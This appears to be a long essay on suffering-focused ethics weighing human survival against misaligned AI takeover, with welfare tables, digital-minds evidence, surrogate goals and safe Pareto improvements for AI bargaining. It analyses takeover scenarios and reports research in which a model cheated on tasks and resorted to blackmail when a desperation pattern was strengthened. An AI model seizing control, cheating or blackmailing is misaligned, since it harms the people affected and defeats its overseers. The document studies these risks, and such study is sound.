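A bigger problem is that the calculation counts the suffering people create on purpose but not the new suffering they cause as a by-product. If by-products only doubled the total, a ratio of forty to one would just break even. Brauner and Grosse-Holz say that some of the most discussed s-risks are side effects, so leaving them out makes survival look much better than it should. They also acknowledge that their result is an upper bound, because there may not be enough suffering in the universe to use up all the resources people would spend relieving it.

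We know that nonhuman animals suffer on Earth. The philosopher David Pearce, whom Brauner and Grosse-Holz quote, argues that only humans or their successors could end the cruelties of nature here. In the discussion of *Wild animal welfare in the far future*, one commenter imagines AI and tiny robots monitoring and managing most of the planet, but doesn't suggest that this would necessarily be good for wild animals. The discussion also includes the objection that assuming wild nature is bad on balance is counterintuitive.

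DiGiovanni considers the chance to help wild animals one of the strongest reasons for someone focused on suffering to favour survival, but he doubts that people will help them. Many environmentalists, and even many ethical vegans, oppose interfering with nature. He also points out that a one-in-a-million chance of people spreading wildlife, or simulations of it, on the scale of a million Earths would add one Earth's worth of wild animals in expectation. That would cancel the benefit of ending all wild-animal suffering here. Whether survival reduces expected wild-animal suffering therefore depends on whether the chance is below one in a million. Nobody has a good way to estimate it, but a figure that low would be hard to defend given how many people admire nature.

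### Catastrophes that humanity survives

Most projects that aim to prevent extinction also affect smaller disasters. In the *Discussion Thread* (2025) for the debate in which MacAskill and Mogensen took part, Peter Wildeford wrote that "human extinction is very hard" and that much work on global catastrophes also addresses other dangers. A pandemic or nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions of people would very likely leave survivors. Brauner and Grosse-Holz fear that the survivors would have worse values, or would rush to develop dangerous technology while competing for scarce resources. They roughly estimate that preventing such catastrophes has half the long-term impact of preventing extinction. They also expect efforts to prevent extinction to promote peace and international cooperation.

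If humanity is going to settle space anyway, a peaceful civilization should do it rather than a brutal one. For someone focused on suffering, this is the strongest part of the case for preventing catastrophes, because it doesn't rely on the value of happy lives. But preventing a catastrophe also makes settlement more likely, since some catastrophes would end civilization for good.

Gloor thinks there is an 80 to 93% chance that a large catastrophe involving nuclear war or biotechnology would only delay space settlement. Some people would probably survive and repopulate, and they could overcome a shortage of fossil fuels given enough time. The delay would hardly matter, since galaxies last for billions of years. He therefore estimates that preventing all such catastrophes would make settlement 10 to 20% more likely. These figures are his personal judgments, formed after talking to researchers,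 and he says he hadn't thought about the question in much detail.

Suppose that settlement is certain if the catastrophe never happens. His figures then imply that, with a 93% chance of recovery, preventing the catastrophe reduces expected suffering only if the recovered civilization would cause at least 8% more suffering than ours. With an 80% chance, it would have to cause at least 25% more.

Gloor thinks things would more likely than not be worse after recovery, but he tentatively judges that this doesn't outweigh the greater chance of settlement. I don't think anyone can predict the cruelty of a future civilization to within 25%, so his numbers support his uncertainty better than his conclusion. Anthis isn't even sure whether things would be better or worse, since survivors of a near-extinction might feel a new sense of shared responsibility or fear one another more.

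The chance of recovery is also open to dispute. The discussion of *Fruit picking as an existential risk* raises the possibility that each collapse uses up resources the next civilization would need, and that even one collapse could permanently prevent expansion to other stars. If recovery were 50% likely, preventing collapse would reduce expected suffering only if the recovered civilization would cause more than twice as much suffering as ours.

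Gloor thinks helping people rebuild after a collapse seems worse than preventing the collapse, because it makes space settlement more likely and the settlers might be crueller than they would have been without a collapse. However, some preparations, such as new ways to produce food in a disaster, might simply let survivors rebuild sooner and from a better starting point.

DiGiovanni accepts that a breakdown of cooperation could make s-risks more likely, and he thinks preventing the catastrophes that would damage cooperation most could be promising. But he points out that people who try to prevent extinction as efficiently as possible will focus on whatever could kill everyone, which is often not what threatens cooperation most. Those who want more cooperation should usually promote it directly. Tomasik was once more hopeful about reducing catastrophic risks, but Brauner and Grosse-Holz report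 that he changed his mind because some dangers, such as malicious biotechnology, seemed fairly likely to cause extinction rather than only mayhem and conflict.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz agree with their critics more than the title of their essay suggests. They say that work against extinction looks "somewhat unexciting or neutral" from the most sceptical moral view they consider, which is strongly focused on suffering and unlikely to change. They make an exception for extinction caused by AI.

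### How small changes reverse the answer

The effects of these considerations add up, so no single one has to be decisive. The table below combines some of the guesses above from a non-offsetting point of view. It sets the suffering that human settlement would cause at 100, then subtracts the suffering that other civilizations would cause if humans died out and the suffering that humans would relieve elsewhere. It leaves out people now alive and the effects of smaller catastrophes.

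| Share of our resources that others would take | Suffering they would cause with the same resources | Suffering from others if humans died out | Suffering humans would relieve | Effect of survival on total suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Same as humans | 30 | 50 | 20 more |
| 30% | Twice as much | 60 | 50 | 10 less |
| 30% | Twice as much | 60 | 25 | 15 more |
| 84% | Same as humans | 84 | 25 | 9 less |
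| 84% | Same as humans | 84 | 0 | 16 more |

The 50 comes from DiGiovanni's ten-to-one ratio, and the 25 comes from the same ratio with a 10% rather than 20% chance of finding beings in need. Both figures favor survival too much, because the ratio doesn't cover suffering that people cause by accident. I therefore find the rows with little or no rescue more realistic. So on a non-offsetting view, settlement more likely than not increases expected suffering, unless other civilizations would be considerably worse than ours. But a modest change in any of these guesses reverses the result.

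It is easier to say what would make settlement less bad. An agreement not to spread wild animals to other planets and protections for digital workers would each reduce human-caused suffering in every row of the table. The case for these measures doesn't depend on knowing whether aliens exist or how cruel they are, and people with symmetric views could support both.

Longtermists in general now focus less on extinction, though not necessarily for these reasons. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, has the impression that they give much more attention to other dangers from AI than they used to. She suggests they may be responding to the speed of AI progress, better prospects for making AI safe, and worries about government in the United States. She also thinks there could be sociological explanations, so she isn't sure how much the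 shift should change anyone's mind.

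## Is a misaligned AI takeover worse than an aligned future full of people?

Human extinction caused by AI differs from other kinds because the AI might settle space itself and create beings there who suffer. So people who care mainly about future suffering can't assume that such an extinction would reduce it, even though it would prevent any misery that human settlers might cause.

Here, an AI system is aligned if its goals fit human values. In a takeover, AI systems gain control of the world and people can't take it back. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the abrupt takeovers that AI safety researchers usually discuss with a slow loss of human influence, as AI replaces people's labour and thought in the economy, culture and the state. The speed of a takeover makes little difference to the comparison below, which depends on what the systems do once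 they are in control.

### Six outcomes and four views

Suppose an aligned future contains 10^20 people. As in the earlier population of 100, a good life has 90 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, and a bad life has 10 of happiness and 60 of suffering. In the dictatorship, a human ruler uses an obedient AI to enforce his order indefinitely. In the near miss, an AI pursues most of what people value, including a universe full of minds, but misunderstands what makes a mind happy. The numbers are invented only to show how the views differ.

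| Outcome | Who lives in it | Total welfare | Welfare of the bad lives | Total suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned, no misery | 10^20 people with good lives | 8 × 10^21 | 0 | 10^21 |
| Aligned, 1% in misery | 10^20 people, 1% of them with bad lives | 7.87 × 10^21 | −5 × 10^19 | 1.05 × 10^21 |
| Dictatorship | 10^20 people: 90% with dull lives (50 happiness, 30 suffering), 10% persecuted and with bad lives | 1.3 × 10^21 | −5 × 10^20 | 3.3 × 10^21 |
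| Empty takeover | Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Takeover with sentient workers | 10^19 workers and simulated beings (10 happiness, 40 suffering) | −3 × 10^20 | −3 × 10^20 | 4 × 10^20 |
| Near miss | 10^20 beings with bad lives | −5 × 10^21 | −5 × 10^21 | 6 × 10^21 |

The takeover with workers has a smaller population because an AI with no interest in minds would create only the minds it could use. All eight billion people now alive die in both takeovers and in the near miss. If each loses 100 units of welfare, the total loss is 8 × 10^11 units.

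The next table ranks the outcomes from best (1) to worst (6). For the offsetting view, it uses Thomas's wide, hard theory of which of two outcomes one ought to choose. It uses the strict version of the momentary reading, on which happiness never compensates for suffering.

| Outcome | Total utilitarianism | Whole-life, offsetting | Whole-life, non-offsetting | Momentary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned, no misery | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
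| Aligned, 1% in misery | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Dictatorship | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Empty takeover | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Takeover with sentient workers | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Near miss | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Total utilitarians and people with the offsetting view agree on the order, but they disagree about how much is at stake. A total utilitarian prefers the flawless future to the empty takeover by about 8 × 10^21 units, because of all the people who would live in it. On the offsetting view those people give nobody a reason to choose it, so only the 8 × 10^11 units at stake for people now alive count in its favour. That is a ten-billionth as much. (As a claim about value, the asymmetry doesn't allow even that much, because of greedy neutrality.)

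Without offsetting, the aligned future with 1% in misery ranks below the empty takeover. Its 10^18 bad lives contain 5 × 10^19 units of negative welfare, more than sixty million times what the living would lose by dying. This future would rank above the empty takeover only if the proportion of bad lives fell below about one in six billion. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) notes that people who see no value in creating happy lives can still want to prevent the deaths of everyone now alive. But if they add up welfare without offsetting, those deaths make the empty universe worse only when the alternative has almost no bad lives.

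The dictatorship also falls, from third place to fifth. It contains as many bad lives as the takeover with workers, and its bad lives are worse. For total utilitarians, the good lives of nine-tenths of the dictator's subjects outweigh this, but on a non-offsetting view good lives can't compensate for bad ones.

On the momentary reading, even the flawless future ranks below both takeovers. Its people have only minor troubles, but there are so many of them that their total suffering is two and a half times that of the miserable workers. Hardly anyone will believe that the flawless future is worse than a galaxy of miserable slaves. Supporters of the momentary reading can avoid this conclusion by counting only extreme suffering, as the threshold views do. The flawless future then ranks first again, provided nobody in it suffers extremely.

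The near miss comes last on every view because the example assumes a very bad one, and many near misses would be milder. The worker takeover's rank also depends on how many minds an indifferent AI would create and how it would treat them. On a non-offsetting view, it would rank above the aligned future with 1% in misery if the AI created fewer than one miserable worker for every sixty people in that future.

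### Would an indifferent AI create minds that suffer?

In *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, Gloor argues that an AI gathering resources in space could create a great many minds as tools, without caring about them. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10^25 minds. By that estimate, an AI could run the 10^19 workers in the example on a millionth of one star's output.

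Sotala and Gloor suggest that a misaligned AI might build workers that feel pain. Pain guides behaviour in many kinds of animals, and the fact that it evolved suggests it may be the simplest way to do so. An AI that needed robots or software agents to avoid damage and mistakes might use pain too if that were the most efficient method. Humans evolved empathy partly because they had to live with one another, but an AI with no rivals would not have that reason to care how its workers felt.

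Happiness might be less useful to an AI than suffering. Sotala and Gloor draw on the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's hypothesis that negative emotions trigger specific responses, such as fleeing from danger, while positive emotions encourage play and exploration, which build skills and friendships over time. An AI running a command economy might benefit from the specific responses but have little use for workers with friends and hobbies. Its workers could then have many bad feelings and few good ones.

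This argument shows that an indifferent AI would not object to making its workers suffer, but it gives less reason to think the AI would need to. Evolution could only modify existing animals, but an engineer can design a mind from scratch. David Pearce has proposed minds that respond to "gradients of bliss", moving from lesser to greater pleasure without ever being in pain. An even simpler possibility is software that responds to errors without feeling anything. Sotala and Gloor also point out that if only minds with a particular kind of model of themselves can suffer, few useful programs may be able to.

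Simulations are another possible source of suffering. An AI might simulate human beings in detail to study psychology, then delete them. It might also rerun the evolution of life to estimate how likely it is to meet aliens, and if the simulation were detailed enough, the animals in it could suffer as real ones do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the mistreatment of simulated minds "mindcrime". An AI would have some reason to run coarser simulations, which need less computing power, but the Center on Long-Term Risk expects detailed ones to give more accurate forecasts.

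The third possibility is conflict. Wars can break out between rational opponents even when both would be better off settling, and the Center's guide argues that the same could happen between AI systems. One of them might create suffering as a tactic even if none of them has suffering as an end goal. But a threat to torture simulated people works only against someone who cares about them, so two AI systems that were both indifferent to suffering would have no reason to threaten each other this way.

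A takeover may not leave a single AI in charge. Gloor thinks that futures with many competing systems may be especially likely to contain sentient programs, because each system would have to model its rivals and react quickly to changes, and these abilities may be connected with sentience. He expects futures under uncompassionate AI to contain vast amounts of both happiness and suffering because there would be so much goal-directed activity. For someone who lets good lives offset bad ones, such a future might be close to neutral, but on a non-offsetting view the happiness wouldn't make up for the suffering.

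Sotala and Gloor also discuss the researcher Carl Shulman's version of the argument that future civilizations will create bliss far more often than agony. The argument is little reassurance about a misaligned takeover, because a single indifferent AI could prevent anyone from creating the bliss. The same technology would make threats to cause suffering more effective.

None of these routes requires malice, and another doesn't even require a takeover. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks*, the text of a 2017 talk, suggests that the first sentient AI systems might be "voiceless", unable to tell anyone in words how they felt, and that people might create huge numbers of them without noticing that they suffered. An aligned future could therefore also contain an underclass of suffering AIs.

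### Why almost getting it right could be worse

A compassionate AI could prevent much of this suffering. Gloor thinks it would run fewer or less detailed simulations and accept slightly less efficient robots if they were happier. Sotala and Gloor add that, with enough control, it could also stop people from causing suffering. Otherwise, competition can force everyone to adopt practices that nobody likes, and better technology can give sadists more power over their victims. Sotala and Gloor therefore describe superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, as both a possible cause of suffering and a possible cure.

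Work on alignment is risky because it may produce an AI that shares most human values but not all of them. Such an AI will care about minds and may fill the universe with them. If it is wrong about what is good for them, its mistake will affect far more beings than an AI with a random goal would have reason to create. Most possible goals have nothing to do with minds, so an AI with a random goal would create them only as tools.

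The mistake could take several forms. An AI told to create as many happy minds as possible could create them in conditions that don't reliably make them happy. An AI's designers could also settle on a definition of suffering too early and leave out, say, simple digital minds that resemble insects. That AI might then simulate wild nature because people find it beautiful, or build elaborate games whose characters can feel. A single player in today's games often kills thousands of computer-controlled opponents, so if those opponents were sentient, they could greatly outnumber the players.

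An AI could also learn human values too faithfully. Sotala and Gloor mention doctors in Victorian London who opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because they feared it would cause improper dreams, which they thought worse than the pain. An AI that gave such values too much weight could preserve suffering that later generations would have wanted to end. Even great respect for freedom could lead to great suffering. If an AI gave every living person a galaxy to rule as they liked, some of them would almost certainly use it for cruelty.

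The worst mistake would be to reverse the goal. An AI that contains a complete description of what humans value might need only one wrong sign to pursue the opposite. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a real, small-scale case in which OpenAI was training a language model to avoid outputs that people rated poorly, but a bug made the model produce as many of them as possible. Competent engineers can therefore miss a sign error, though one might not go unnoticed for long in a far more powerful system, which its makers would presumably test more carefully.

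Even a perfectly aligned AI could attract suffering, because its compassion would give ruthless rivals a reason to threaten simulated people.

Gloor thinks that most failures of this kind would cause about as much suffering as an ordinary misaligned AI, and that only the worst would cause much more. To see how much those few could matter, using the numbers in the example, suppose alignment research turns some of a hundred takeovers with sentient workers into near misses and the rest into aligned futures.

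| View | Near misses per hundred at which the research does more harm than good |
|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | 64 |
| Whole-life, offsetting | 64 |
| Whole-life, non-offsetting | 7 |

On a non-offsetting view, the workers in a hundred takeovers have a total of 3 × 10^22 units of negative welfare, as much as six near misses contain. If half of the takeovers would have been empty, three near misses would cancel the benefit. These calculations also assume that all the other aligned futures are flawless, which is optimistic.

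This is why Gloor judges that alignment work is "probably positive" for people mainly concerned with preventing bad futures, though its effects vary widely. He expects it to be roughly neutral or slightly positive if researchers pay little attention to the worst failures, and strongly positive if they take great care to avoid them. The Center's guide is more cautious, expressing doubt that making AI more aligned reliably reduces s-risks, since this could also help a malevolent person control a powerful system.

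Gloor's judgement seems reasonable if a takeover by an indifferent AI would cause a lot of suffering. If the takeover would probably leave the universe empty, the case for that judgement is much weaker for someone with a non-offsetting view, because alignment would then prevent little suffering and could still go wrong.

### Would a dictator be worse than an AI?

In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson compares a takeover by AI with a takeover by a person who uses AI, and leans towards thinking the AI takeover would be less bad. He finds present-day AI systems kinder and more honest than most people, and argues that this is because AI companies try to reward only good behaviour, while evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty.

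But the comparison has to be between an AI and a person who have each seized power. A takeover would be strong evidence that the AI's training had gone wrong. Davidson thinks it would mainly show that developers had failed to make the AI accept human control, and would reveal less about its other values. A person who seizes the world is likely to be unusually ruthless. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, sadism and psychopathy tend to go together with narcissism and a talent for manipulation, so the people who most enjoy cruelty may be unusually good at gaining power. Even a ruler who isn't sadistic may believe that his enemies deserve to suffer. But Davidson notes that a secure dictator with limitless wealth would have less to gain from mistreating anyone.

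Davidson's greatest worry about AI is that future systems will learn mostly from automated tasks, such as writing software, and will acquire drives that make them productive rather than kind. Such systems might use the future for something that has almost no value to people. For a total utilitarian, this would be nearly as bad as extinction. This loss matters far less under the strict asymmetry, so Davidson's conclusion is stronger for someone with a non-offsetting view. As long as its software couldn't suffer, an AI obsessed with well-organised code would be a much less frightening ruler than a vengeful human.

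Not everyone agrees with Davidson. In a discussion of his essay *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter recalled that people at the Center on Long-Term Risk had often debated the question, and that several who considered it had concluded that a human takeover would probably be better in expectation than an AI takeover. AI could also acquire human vices. The Center's guide warns that training can favour spite, or teach an AI to imitate the vengefulness in human writing, and gives Microsoft's Bing chatbot as an early example.

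SmarterArticles' *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude* (2026) describes a public project called the AI Torture Chamber, which pushes small language models into strongly negative internal states and records the text they produce, including one model's description of feeling as if it were drowning. Nobody knows whether the project hurts anything, but it shows that if digital minds could suffer, anyone with a laptop might be able to torment them.

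### Evidence about digital minds

How populated these futures would be depends largely on whether computers can be conscious. For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in early 2025 with expertise in digital minds, AI, forecasting, philosophy and related fields. They asked only about digital minds with a capacity for welfare at least roughly equal to a human's.

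| Question | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Are digital minds possible in principle? | 90% likely |
| Will they exist by 2030? | 20% likely |
| Will they exist by 2050? | 50% likely |
| How soon after the first one will their total capacity for welfare match that of a billion humans? | Within five years |
| What share will people have created on purpose? | 37% |

If these forecasts are roughly right, digital minds would multiply much faster than any human population, and most of them might be by-products. On a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive), the participants' median forecast for the net welfare of digital minds ten years after the first one was 5, although 20% of those who answered expected it to be negative. The optimists thought developers would design digital minds to be happy, or that happy ones would work better. The pessimists expected people to treat them as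 tools, and some thought training might be intensely unpleasant.

These answers are less reassuring on a non-offsetting view, because a population with positive net welfare can still contain many miserable minds. The questions also cover only the first ten years, when participants expected companies to produce most digital minds. Some participants mentioned that misaligned AI might create digital minds, but they weren't asked how those minds would fare. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who consider digital minds likely or important.

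Research on existing systems offers some indirect evidence. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic found 171 internal patterns in its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotions and influence its behaviour, according to the June 2026 Digital Minds Newsletter. The model cheated on tasks and resorted to blackmail more often when they strengthened the pattern for desperation, and less often when they strengthened the one for calm.

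This gives Sotala and Gloor's argument about workers mixed support. Something that functions like a negative emotion can arise in an AI without anyone planning it and steer the AI's behaviour. But in this case desperation made the model worse at doing what its makers wanted, so an efficient AI might prefer calm workers. Anthropic's researchers don't claim that the model feels anything. The newsletter also covers a study by the Center for AI Safety, which found that larger models score lower on a measure of "functional wellbeing". Insults and attempts to get round the models' safety rules lowered the score further. The philosopher Jeff Sebo called the study rigorous but said it remains unclear whether the models have any welfare or are only playing a role.

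*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tested whether five leading AI models would treat other models considerately in seven settings. Their behaviour often looked considerate. Claude Opus 4.8, which showed the most regard, was the most likely to support a subordinate model that expressed distress. It was also more considerate towards larger models, towards its own model family and when it had less to lose by helping. If future AI rulers had the same tendencies, small, silent and unfamiliar minds would get the least protection, and the voiceless minds in the Center's talk could be all three. The study can't show whether the models acted out of concern for one another, and a system that seized power might behave quite differently.

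Brain emulation could produce digital minds by another route. According to the Digital Minds Newsletter, the start-up Eon Systems announced that it had connected a simulated fruit fly brain to a simulated body that walks, grooms and feeds. The company keeps each simulation short, partly because it isn't sure what the fly might experience, and plans to emulate a mouse next. One critic objects that the body model, not the brain's wiring, drives the behaviour, so the simulation is not yet a real copy of a fly. If the method eventually works, the detailed simulations of evolution that worry Gloor will seem less far-fetched.

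Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, says in *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026) that AI systems are "internally hollow" and cannot suffer. Anthropic treats the question as open, and since November 2026 its rules have banned sustained and needless cruelty towards its models. Elgan ridicules this ban as irrational in *Is AI conscious?* (2026). The philosopher David Chalmers thinks no available test can settle whether an AI is conscious, and that the current evidence is weak on both sides. His position seems the most defensible, and it allows a wide range of reasonable probabilities that an AI is conscious.

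For someone with a non-offsetting view, doubts about machine sentience make a takeover look less bad. If the people in the aligned future are biological and 1% of them are miserable, their bad lives contain 5 × 10^19 units of negative welfare. The AI's workers have 3 × 10^20 units if they can suffer and none if they can't, so the takeover is less bad in expectation if the chance that they can suffer is below one in six. If the people in the aligned future are digital too, the same doubt applies to both populations and hardly affects the comparison. But Gloor adds that even if computers can't be conscious, an AI that found conscious minds useful might build them out of whatever material can support consciousness.

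## Which AI work does a concern with future suffering favour?

Much of the AI work that a concern with future suffering favours is ordinary safety work, which someone who worries only about extinction would also want. Alignment would prevent a takeover by a system that didn't care whether its workers suffered. Better security at AI companies would make it harder for a sadist to steal a powerful model, and coordination between companies would ease the pressure to skip safety tests.

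A concern with future suffering gives more weight to how an AI fails than a concern with extinction does. Suppose there is a 20% chance of an AI takeover, and one takeover in ten would fill space with misery. One project would lower the chance of a takeover to 19%. Another would leave it at 20% but halve the share of takeovers that lead to misery. The first project cuts the chance of a takeover that leads to misery from 2% to 1.9%, and the second cuts it to 1%. Someone who only wants to prevent extinction has no reason to fund the second project, but for someone with a non-offsetting view, the second is probably much better.

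In its *Model Persona Research Agenda*, the Center on Long-Term Risk says that if AI systems end up misaligned, it would rather they were indifferent than malicious, cooperative than uncooperative, and uninterested in settling space. The Center's guide adds that bringing the risk of misalignment close to zero may require new ways of building AI, while avoiding the worst failures may take only rough steering of a system's preferences. So someone pessimistic about alignment could still do useful work.

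### Conflict between AI systems

If AI systems with different goals could reliably reach agreements, nobody would have a reason to carry out a threat to create suffering.

Agreement can fail even when both sides want it. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni imagines two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either finds out. Each could promise to back down if the demands clashed, but a rival who knew this would have a reason to demand more. Standard bargaining theories recommend particular fair divisions, which doesn't help if the two sides disagree about what is fair.

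One simple answer is to build AI that never gives in to threats, so that nobody gains by making them. In the discussion of *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, a defender of this policy argues that committing to threaten such an agent would be irrational. The reply is that the threatener may have committed earlier, while expecting the agent to follow a different policy. This is a serious problem for anyone worried about suffering, because refusing then leads to the harm they wanted to avoid.

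### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that someone gives an AI so that threats will target something harmless. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann named it in a blog post the following year, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice tells Bob to leave a local market or she will spend $100 on negative ads about his business. Bob has handed such decisions to an AI agent, which he instructs to care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about her spending $100 on the ads. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead.

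For example, suppose that leaving the market would cost Bob $400 and earn Alice $300, that the ads would do $1,000 of damage, and that Bob's agent gives in to 70% of threats.

| | Alice threatens to run ads | Alice threatens to burn money |
|---|---|---|
| Agent gives in (70%) | Bob loses $400, Alice gains $300 | Bob loses $400, Alice gains $300 |
| Agent refuses, Alice carries out the threat (30%) | Bob loses $1,000, Alice loses $100 | Bob loses nothing, Alice loses $100 |
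| Average result | Bob loses $580, Alice gains $180 | Bob loses $280, Alice gains $180 |

Alice does equally well with either threat, so she has no reason to object. Bob's average loss falls by more than half. If the original threat had been to torture simulated people, the change would have spared them. DiGiovanni suggests giving Alice a reason to switch by making the agent care slightly more about the surrogate than about the original target.

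This depends on the agent treating the two threats alike. An agent that knows burning money won't hurt Bob may refuse more often, and then Alice will go back to the ads. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore tested whether language models could respond the same way to both. With help from GPT-4, they wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat, an equally costly threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as spending $100 baking pineapple pizzas. They sampled 20 answers per scenario. They wanted a modified model to give in to the money-burning threat as often as the unmodified model gave in to the ordinary one.

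They compared four methods. The simplest was a prompt explaining surrogate goals. The second was fine-tuning, or further training, on examples of the desired responses. The third used three separate requests to detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the ordinary threat it stands for, and respond to the translation. The model that made the final decision never saw that the original threat was harmless. The fourth used the same three steps with a model specially trained to translate.

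Oesterheld and colleagues found that fine-tuning and a three-step method worked about equally well, and both did far better than the prompt. The three-step methods had the fewest side effects. To check whether the model had come to oppose burning money in general, the tests for side effects included 1,216 situations in which money would burn for reasons unrelated to threats and the model could prevent it.

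The models dated from 2023 and could only give in or refuse. Some tended to refuse every threat, so the researchers wrote prompts that produced more varied behaviour. The experiment shows that a language model can treat a surrogate threat much like a real one. It didn't include a live opponent, so it can't show whether threateners would trust the agent enough to change their threats.

### Safe Pareto improvements

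Surrogate goals are one example of a safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. It is safe if this is true no matter how the parties would otherwise have bargained, so they don't have to agree on who would have won.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates this with the game of Chicken, in which two players each choose to dare or swerve. In the paper's version, the second player can also concede, but she never would, because swerving is always better for her. Before playing, the players agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on slips of paper and then act as their agreement prescribes. In the table, the first number in each pair is the first player's payoff.

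| What they choose | Ordinary game | With the agreement | How they carry it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | A lottery with a 5/12 chance of a crash; otherwise both swerve |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | First dares, second concedes, and first pays her 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Second concedes and first pays her 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Second concedes and first pays her 4 |

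The agreement halves every payoff and then adds 2.5. This leaves the strategic problem unchanged, so the players should choose as they would in the ordinary game, and no result is worse for either of them than it would be without the agreement.

The players change all the payoffs together because softening only the crash can increase their losses from crashes. Suppose they changed the crash payoff from −9 to −2 and left everything else alone. The ordinary game has an equilibrium in which each player dares one time in six, so they crash about 3% of the time. In the corresponding equilibrium with the softer crash, each dares two times in five, and they crash 16% of the time. Each player's average loss from crashes rises from 0.25 to 0.32. Under the full agreement, they still dare one time in six, and the lottery reduces real crashes to about 1%. So making conflict between AI systems less harmful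 could increase the total harm if it also made the systems more willing to risk conflict.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also prove when such agreements are possible. An outcome is efficient if no available alternative would help one player without hurting the other. If two players can make binding agreements and destroy some of their own gains, but can't pay each other, an improvement that preserves the structure of the game exists in only two cases. Either none of the outcomes they might reach is efficient, or exactly one pair of payoffs is, and it gives the highest possible payoff to at least one player whose payoff could have been different. In Chicken without the option to concede, the payoff pairs (5, 1) and (1, 5) are both efficient, so the theorem rules out softening the crash in this way.

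Other arrangements are more powerful. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that if players can also sell an outsider a contract whose value depends on how the game turns out, improvements exist in nearly every game where the players' interests aren't completely opposed. In their computer experiments on randomly generated games, improvements were more common and larger with the new methods, especially payments between players, than with earlier ones. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) applies similar reasoning to someone deciding which game other people will play. That person can sometimes show that one game is better than another without predicting how anyone will play either game.

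These theorems cover only the players' own payoffs. If two warring AIs don't care about the sentient programs they use as soldiers, an agreement could benefit both AIs and do nothing for the programs. Surrogate goals are more useful for reducing suffering when one side wants to protect the victims.

### Would AI systems agree to these improvements?

Another kind of improvement keeps both sides' demands as they are but changes what happens if talks fail. In an example of DiGiovanni's, two agents are negotiating over the values of a successor AI. One demands a 50% share, and the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Under a "renegotiation" agreement, both make the same demands as before, but if talks fail, each tries to take over without using the device. In a gentler version they simulate a war and accept the result. (A simulation detailed enough to contain soldiers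 who suffer would defeat the purpose.)

Each side has to worry that the other will demand more once failure is less harmful. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies agents that submit programs able to respond to one another's commitments. It gives conditions under which each agent would prefer to include a renegotiation clause, and no agent would then do worse than if it had given the others everything they asked for. The conditions are demanding because the agents must commit simultaneously, be able to check how other programs would have behaved in different circumstances, and not expect those who reject renegotiation to bargain harder against those who accept it.

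DiGiovanni now wants to know how much the result depends on these assumptions. He also says that one of the paper's procedures needs reworking, because offering a fallback unconditionally invites exploitation. His agenda therefore leaves the question of when agents would agree partly open.

DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but he thinks people have reason to work on them now because early decisions could prevent AIs from using them. For example, if developers forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, and a war then kills everyone who could approve, the AI can no longer adopt a surrogate goal. He proposes an exception for this case and thinks it would add little risk of misalignment. But an AI trying to change its values might exploit any exception, so developers have some reason to prefer the simpler rule.

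Less intrusive work includes testing whether current models recommend commitments that would prevent later agreements. In *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, DiGiovanni (2026) describes a way to do this, following some initial experiments. DiGiovanni acknowledges that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and that evidence from current models may not apply to future ones.

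### Designing AI to fail harmlessly

Fail-safe design is meant to make the outcome less terrible if alignment fails. One precaution against near misses is to keep an AI's goals far from any that a small error could turn into a goal of causing suffering. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, called this precaution "separation from hyperexistential risk". A hyperexistential risk is a risk of outcomes worse than extinction.

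For example, an AI that only designs industrial materials doesn't need a detailed description of human happiness and misery. If an engineer accidentally reversed its goal, it might produce useless materials but would have no reason to create suffering. But a narrow system can't make the broad moral judgements that a compassionate AI would need to prevent suffering elsewhere. Gloor also suggests training early systems to plan only over short periods and not to model distant superintelligences, which would give them fewer opportunities to enter dangerous conflicts.

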